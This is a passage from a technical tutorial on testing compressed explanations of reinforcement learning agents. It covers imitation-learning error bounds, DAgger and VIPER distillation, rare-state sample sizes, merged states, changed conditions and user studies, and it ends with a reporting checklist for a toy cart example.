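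Bits don't measure how easy an explanation is to read. Like a count of dimensions, they leave out the rule that produces the compressed state. Criteria based on description length come closer because they also include the length of the description itself. Schubert explains that in k-means, these criteria count the bits needed to store the cluster centres as well as the remaining errors. The equivalent for an explanation would add the length of the rules that assign states to groups. The cart's three groups would then take more than 0.52 bits, since the rules have to use all three readings. But two rules of the same length can still differ in how easily people follow them, which can only be tested by asking people to use them.

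## Testing the explanation on the agent and on readers

An error curve helps someone choose the size of an explanation, but each point on it is an average over recorded steps. An explanation with a low average error can still fail over a whole episode, in a rare emergency or when a reader uses it. The tests below check for these failures. It makes sense to run them in order, because an explanation that fails a test on the agent doesn't need an expensive study with people.

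### Running the surrogate in the environment

The cart's obstacle-and-speed surrogate agrees with the policy in 96.2% of visited states. If disagreements were independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without any would be $0.962^{100}$, or about 2%. Even with 99% agreement, it would be about 37%.

A single disagreement may be harmless, but it can also lead the surrogate into states missing from its training data, where it makes more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on the damage. Suppose an episode has $T$ steps, each reward is between 0 and 1, and the surrogate disagrees with the agent in a share $\epsilon$ of the agent's visited states. Then

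$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le T^2\epsilon$$

The chance of at least one disagreement in an episode is at most $T\epsilon$, the sum of the chances at each step. An episode with a disagreement can lose at most $T$, so the expected loss is at most $T^2\epsilon$. Doubling the episode length therefore quadruples this bound.

For 100 steps with the cart's surrogate, the bound on the loss in return is $100^2 \times 0.038 = 380$. The largest possible return is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 would require 99.95% agreement. With 1,000 steps, guaranteeing a loss of at most 5% of the maximum return would require 99.995% agreement.

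Some tasks reach this worst case, such as walking along a ridge where one slip ends the episode. Ross and colleagues' second bound covers tasks that allow recovery, such as driving on a wide road, where a robot that drifts can steer back. Let $u$ be the most return that one wrong action can lose if the agent takes over afterwards, and let $\epsilon$ now be the disagreement rate in the states the surrogate reaches. The loss is then at most $uT\epsilon$, which is 2 when $u = 2$, $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. An agreement score from the agent's own recordings doesn't measure this $\epsilon$, so the tester has to run the surrogate and check what the agent would have done in each state.

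Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth is avoidable in some cases. They train the imitator with a logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to the expert's action. They prove that, for a deterministic expert that uses the same rule at every step, the number of recordings needed grows only linearly with episode length, and need not grow at all if the total reward has a fixed range. However, their main results assume that the imitator can reproduce the expert exactly. A compressed explanation usually can't, and more recordings won't make up for a feature it leaves out.

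With continuous actions, errors can grow much faster. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct tasks where the error during a run exceeds the error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. This happens even though disturbances to the system die out on their own. The proof uses two systems that an imitator can't distinguish using the recordings. An imitator that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a task, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

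The result applies to smooth, deterministic imitators that learn only from recordings. This includes a linear formula for the humanoid's torques but not a tree with a constant output in each leaf, because the tree's output jumps at the thresholds. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of states also avoid the problem. Even so, a small mean squared error is weak evidence that a linear surrogate can control a robot.

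### Correcting the training data with DAgger and VIPER

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, gives the surrogate examples from the states it reaches itself:

1. Run the agent, record its states and actions, and fit a surrogate.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states it reaches.
3. Find the action the agent would take in each of these states.
4. Add these examples to the earlier ones and refit the surrogate.
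5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the version that performs best in validation.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tests DAgger in a kart-racing game, where a linear controller learns to imitate a human expert. A controller trained only on the expert's laps didn't improve with more data, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each.

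In a Mario game, a controller trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings didn't show what to do right beside one. An explanation fitted to those recordings would have the same gap.

DAgger can also make an explanation worse. A small surrogate can't fit every state well, and DAgger adds some states that the agent rarely visits. Fitting them may reduce agreement in the agent's usual states, so agreement should be measured separately on the usual states and the added ones.

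*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, which follows the same loop but samples each state in proportion to the most that a wrong action there could reduce the expected reward. A small tree then uses its few branches on the states where the choice of action matters most. The table shows the smallest trees that reached each score in the Atari game Pong.

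| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 (maximum) | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

The last point makes VIPER's tree six times as large. Someone who wants to read the tree may prefer to give up that point.

Bastani and colleagues also show why agreement can mislead even in the states the surrogate reaches. In a ten-step version of their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best policy walks left and leaves through an exit just before the left end, for a reward of 30. The reward is zero at the left end and 29.5 at the right end. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the best policy in nine of its ten steps but earns nothing, because it misses the one decision that determines the return. A surrogate that always goes right earns 29.5, but it is a terrible explanation of the best policy because it agrees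 in only one step.

Better training data can't make up for a surrogate that is too simple. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that trees from VIPER perform poorly when no tree approximates the agent well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance, so they may also be larger than necessary. A surrogate can nearly match the agent's return and still be far too large to read. For a simulated cheetah, Bastani and colleagues' tree had a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes.

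### Rare and high-stakes states

A run of ordinary episodes may contain few of the states that matter most, so these need a separate test. If the true disagreement rate in some kind of state is $p$, the chance of seeing no disagreement in $n$ independent states is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

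With 300 states and no disagreement, the rate is therefore below about 1%.

| Claim at 95% confidence | States needed, with no disagreement |
|---|---|
| Rate below 10% | 29 |
| Rate below 5% | 59 |
| Rate below 1% | 299 |
| Rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single disagreement among 300 states raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The count applies to each kind of state separately. The cart charges in 3.8% of steps, so collecting 300 charging decisions takes about 7,900 steps. The cart is moving fast, near an obstacle and low on battery in only 0.2% of steps, so collecting 300 examples of that combination would take 150,000 steps. Starting a simulator directly in such states is much quicker, provided they could really occur.

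Consecutive steps are not independent. Suppose a test uses 30 states from each of ten episodes, and the correlation between results within an episode is $\rho = 0.5$. With $m$ states per episode, the effective number of states is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{300}{1 + 29 \times 0.5} \approx 19$$

A clean result then limits the rate only to about 14%. Taking one state from each of 300 episodes avoids the problem.

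Another option is to count whole episodes. If 59 independent episodes pass without a disagreement, we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all episodes would too, however correlated the steps within an episode are. This is a much stronger result than a 1% disagreement rate per step, which could still mean that 63% of 100-step episodes contain a disagreement.

The test states must also be new. If someone tries ten explanations on the same states and reports one with no disagreements, it may have passed by luck. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by ten, which raises the number of states needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 528.

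Bastani and colleagues found a failure that ordinary testing had missed. They trained a network to play a simplified Pong with one paddle, and it got a perfect score in 50 games. A VIPER tree with 31 nodes also played perfectly. They then used a solver to search for a starting state from which the ball would get past the tree's paddle, and it found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network didn't fail there. Fifty games without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below about 6%.

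A solver can check every state, unlike a test on sampled states, but it needs an exact model of the task. Bastani and colleagues could run this check on the simplified game, which had five state features and simple physics, but not on the Atari version, because they had no model of its dynamics.

Without a model, one can test the recorded states where a wrong action would lose the most reward, and the moments before known failures. The agent's value estimates may not reflect some dangers, so the tests should also include situations that someone who knows the task considers dangerous. Such a person could have anticipated, for example, the Breakout agent's failure to start a second board.

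### States that the explanation merges

Two states are merged if the explanation gives a reader no way to tell them apart, for instance because they fall in the same group or differ only in a dropped feature. If the agent acts differently in them, the explanation must be wrong about at least one. Looking for such pairs shows where the explanation fails and often what it lacks:

1. Record the agent in fresh episodes.
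2. Find pairs of states that the explanation merges.
3. Compare the agent's actions, or its action probabilities, in each pair.
4. Report how often they differ, and print the pairs that differ most.

The best pairs of states for testing an explanation are alike in everything it keeps and as different as possible in what it drops. Choosing pairs at random is less efficient. Suppose an explanation of the cart leaves out the battery, and the tester compares states with the same obstacle and speed readings in which the cart isn't braking. The agent's actions differ in only 7.7% of random pairs of this kind, but they always differ if the tester picks such pairs with different battery readings.

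Continuous features rarely match exactly, so one has to use pairs of states whose kept features are nearly equal. The agent's actions in the two states might then differ because of the small remaining gap in those features. To see how much of the difference comes from the dropped features, one can compare these pairs with others that are equally close in the kept features and also close in the dropped ones.

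The solver's counterexample in Pong had a similar cause. Bastani and colleagues traced it to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and repaired the tree by adding a node at the top that chooses a safer action for that region. A repair to an explanation should instead use the agent's own action, even if it is a bad one.

Averages can hide merged states too. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) extends the CAPS policy graphs by giving each group of states two averages, one of the agent's estimated future reward and one of its estimated risk of breaking a safety rule. If 99 states in a group have a risk of 1% and one has a risk of 90%, the graph shows 1.9%. Printing the highest risk beside the average would show that the group contains a dangerous state.

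Whether an explanation has failed depends on what it is meant to tell the reader. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) group states connected by paths the agent is likely to take, then pick out "strategic states" that many of those paths pass through. In the Four Rooms grid, their groups almost match the rooms and the strategic states are the doors. This explanation describes where the agent is heading, so the right test is to start the agent in different parts of a room and count how often it goes through the predicted door. A test that compared the agent's actions within each group would wrongly fail the explanation, because the agent moves in several directions within a room.

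### Changed conditions

An explanation can become less accurate without any change in the agent. Suppose the cart moves to a yard where obstacles are near half the time, or its battery ages and is low 30% of the time. If the readings stay independent, agreement changes as follows:

| Surrogate | Original conditions | More obstacles | Older battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle and speed | 96.2% | 97.0% | 71.5% |
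| Battery only | 95.0% | 75.0% | 95.0% |

The two surrogates are almost equally good in the original conditions, but each depends on a different event staying rare. Testing a few plausible changes to those conditions can therefore help choose between explanations of similar size.

Shefin and colleagues measured action agreement for an agent that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Agreement was 63.4% in normal conditions and 42.8% under an attack that forced the agent to take harmful actions. They simulated about 2,000 steps for each agent and averaged the scores over five graphs.

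The drop is large, but it doesn't show how accurate an existing explanation remains when the agent is attacked. New graphs appear to have been built for the attacked agent, so the two scores describe different explanations. The attacker also chose some of the attacked agent's recorded actions, which makes the recorded actions harder to predict from the agent's policy. For three agents with added safety mechanisms, agreement was even lower, between 31.7% and 34.3%. Without the majority-action baseline, it is hard to say how much information any of these graphs gives about the agent's next action.

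The risk estimates were also inaccurate. The paper's introduction reports an error below 33.5% even under attack, but in its results only one agent's error was that low. The error was 43.1% for the attacked agent and up to 62.8% for the others.

A clearer test would change one condition, measure again how well the unchanged original explanation agrees with the agent, and then fit a new explanation of the same size under the new conditions. If the new explanation agrees much better, the original was out of date. If both agree poorly, the agent's behaviour has probably become harder to summarise at that size.

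Luss and colleagues made a small change of this sort in a simplified Pac-Man game by removing three pieces of food from the starting board, then generated the explanation again. On average, Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state moved by 0.63 squares. The explanation was therefore fairly stable, although this doesn't show that it was correct.

### Studies with readers

The xSRL study had 270 participants, some of them students and the rest recruited online. It compared three kinds of explanation for three agents with different safety mechanisms, and assigned 30 people to each of the nine conditions. The local explanation gave estimates of reward and risk at selected moments, the CAPS graph summarised the whole policy, and the xSRL graph combined the two.

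Participants watched videos of the agent succeeding normally, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with its safety mechanism on. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They received $1.50 plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

| Explanation | Correct, safety mechanism off | Correct, safety mechanism on |
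|---|---|---|
| Local estimates | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| CAPS graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL graph | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined explanation works best, but the evidence is thin. Each percentage represents about 270 answers, so the 3.7-point advantage over CAPS is only about one standard error, even if all the answers were independent. With the safety mechanism off, there was no difference between the combined explanation and CAPS. The 12-point advantage of either graph over the local estimates in that condition is more convincing. The 40.2% reported for the CAPS graph with one of the agents also seems to be a misprint, because the average of 73.7% would require about 68%.

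Luss and colleagues trained one agent to eat food in the Pac-Man game and another to hunt the ghost, then asked people which of the two an explanation described. Each person saw ten explanations based on strategic states and ten based on a VIPER tree, which the researchers drew as pictures of the board. They analysed 32 responses, after removing five that were probably duplicates. People identified the agent more accurately with strategic states, and the difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.01$). They marked fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25% of the tree-based ones.

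The task suits strategic states because they show what the agent is trying to reach. A tree gives the next action, so asking readers to predict Pac-Man's next move might well have produced the opposite result. This is a good reason to test readers on the question the explanation is supposed to answer.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler and colleagues measured the computing time and size of roughly 40,000 simplified policies instead of testing them with people. Computing time represents the effort of following one decision, and size represents the effort of reading the whole policy. Before measuring, they rewrote every policy as a plain sequence of sums and comparisons. Without this step, policies of the same type had almost the same scores even when their sizes were very different.

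The two measurements, time and size, can rank policies differently. Trees did better than small neural networks on time, but a network could do better on size. A balanced tree with 128 leaves contains 127 comparisons but needs only seven for one decision, so a reader who checks single decisions can use a larger tree than a reader who has to understand the whole policy.

Kohler and colleagues also trained a model to predict these scores from features of the task. The number of state dimensions accounted for 81% of the model's total importance score for computing time and 36% for policy size. The number of action dimensions accounted for 1% and 2%, respectively. Fairly simple policies could play *Pong*, which has 20 state dimensions, but none of the simplified policies solved *Seaquest*, which has 180. These results support reducing the state dimensions before the action dimensions, but they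 come from only 16 tasks, and the tasks with the most dimensions also differed in kind from the others.

### How large an explanation readers can use

None of these studies shows how many features, groups or rules readers can handle. Neither human study varied only the size of the explanation. The xSRL graph adds estimates and labels to a CAPS graph, changing the content as well as the amount, and the study of strategic states compared two kinds of explanation. Kohler and colleagues varied size but didn't test readers. They cite older work in which people rated models of the same type differently depending on the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the comparison of CAPS graphs of different sizes comes closer to the test needed, but it covered only one small task.

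A direct study would explain the same agent in the same format at several sizes and randomly assign readers to one size each. Readers would predict the agent's action in new states, including rare ones, and researchers would compare these predictions with the agent's actual actions. ReShap's human study tested whether people could follow a tree, not whether the tree was right.

Scoring readers' answers against the agent matters because a larger explanation can be more faithful but less useful. Suppose a small explanation is right 85% of the time and readers apply it correctly 95% of the time. If these errors are independent and never cancel out, readers are right $0.85 \times 0.95 = 81\%$ of the time. If a larger explanation is right 95% of the time but readers apply it correctly only 80% of the time, they are right 76% of the time. Reliably detecting a difference this small would take more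 than 1,000 independent answers per group, many more than the studies above collected for each explanation.

There is also little evidence on whether trust increases with an explanation's fidelity. Shefin and colleagues asked participants which of two agents was safer and how confident they were. With the local explanation of one agent, 40% chose correctly and 53% reported high confidence, while with the CAPS graph of another, the figures were 90% and 45%. Across the nine conditions, the correlation between the two percentages is about 0.2. However, these ratings measure confidence in an answer rather than trust. Participants had also already seen in the videos which agent failed, and without a group that saw only the videos, the study can't show what the explanations added.

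To test trust properly, researchers could give some readers an accurate explanation and others one with known errors. If the second group trusts its explanation as much as the first, high ratings are not evidence of fidelity. Luss and colleagues' participants rated strategic states higher for completeness and satisfaction, but without such a comparison, the ratings show only which format people preferred.

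### What to report

The checklist below shows what should accompany a compressed explanation, with the cart's obstacle-and-speed surrogate as an example.

| Item | Entry for the cart |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict the next action |
| Size, and how it was chosen | Two of three readings; limit set at two |
| What it leaves out | The battery reading and all charging |
| Agreement, with the baseline | 96.2%, against 91.2% for always driving |
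| Recall for each action | Braking 100%, driving 100%, charging 0% |
| Result of running it | The battery runs flat; agreement falls towards 5% |
| Rare states, with the number tested | Wrong in all 300 charging states |
| Worst merged pair | Clear road, battery full or low: the agent drives in one and charges in the other |
| Changed conditions | 71.5% agreement if the battery is low 30% of the time |
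| Test with readers | None |
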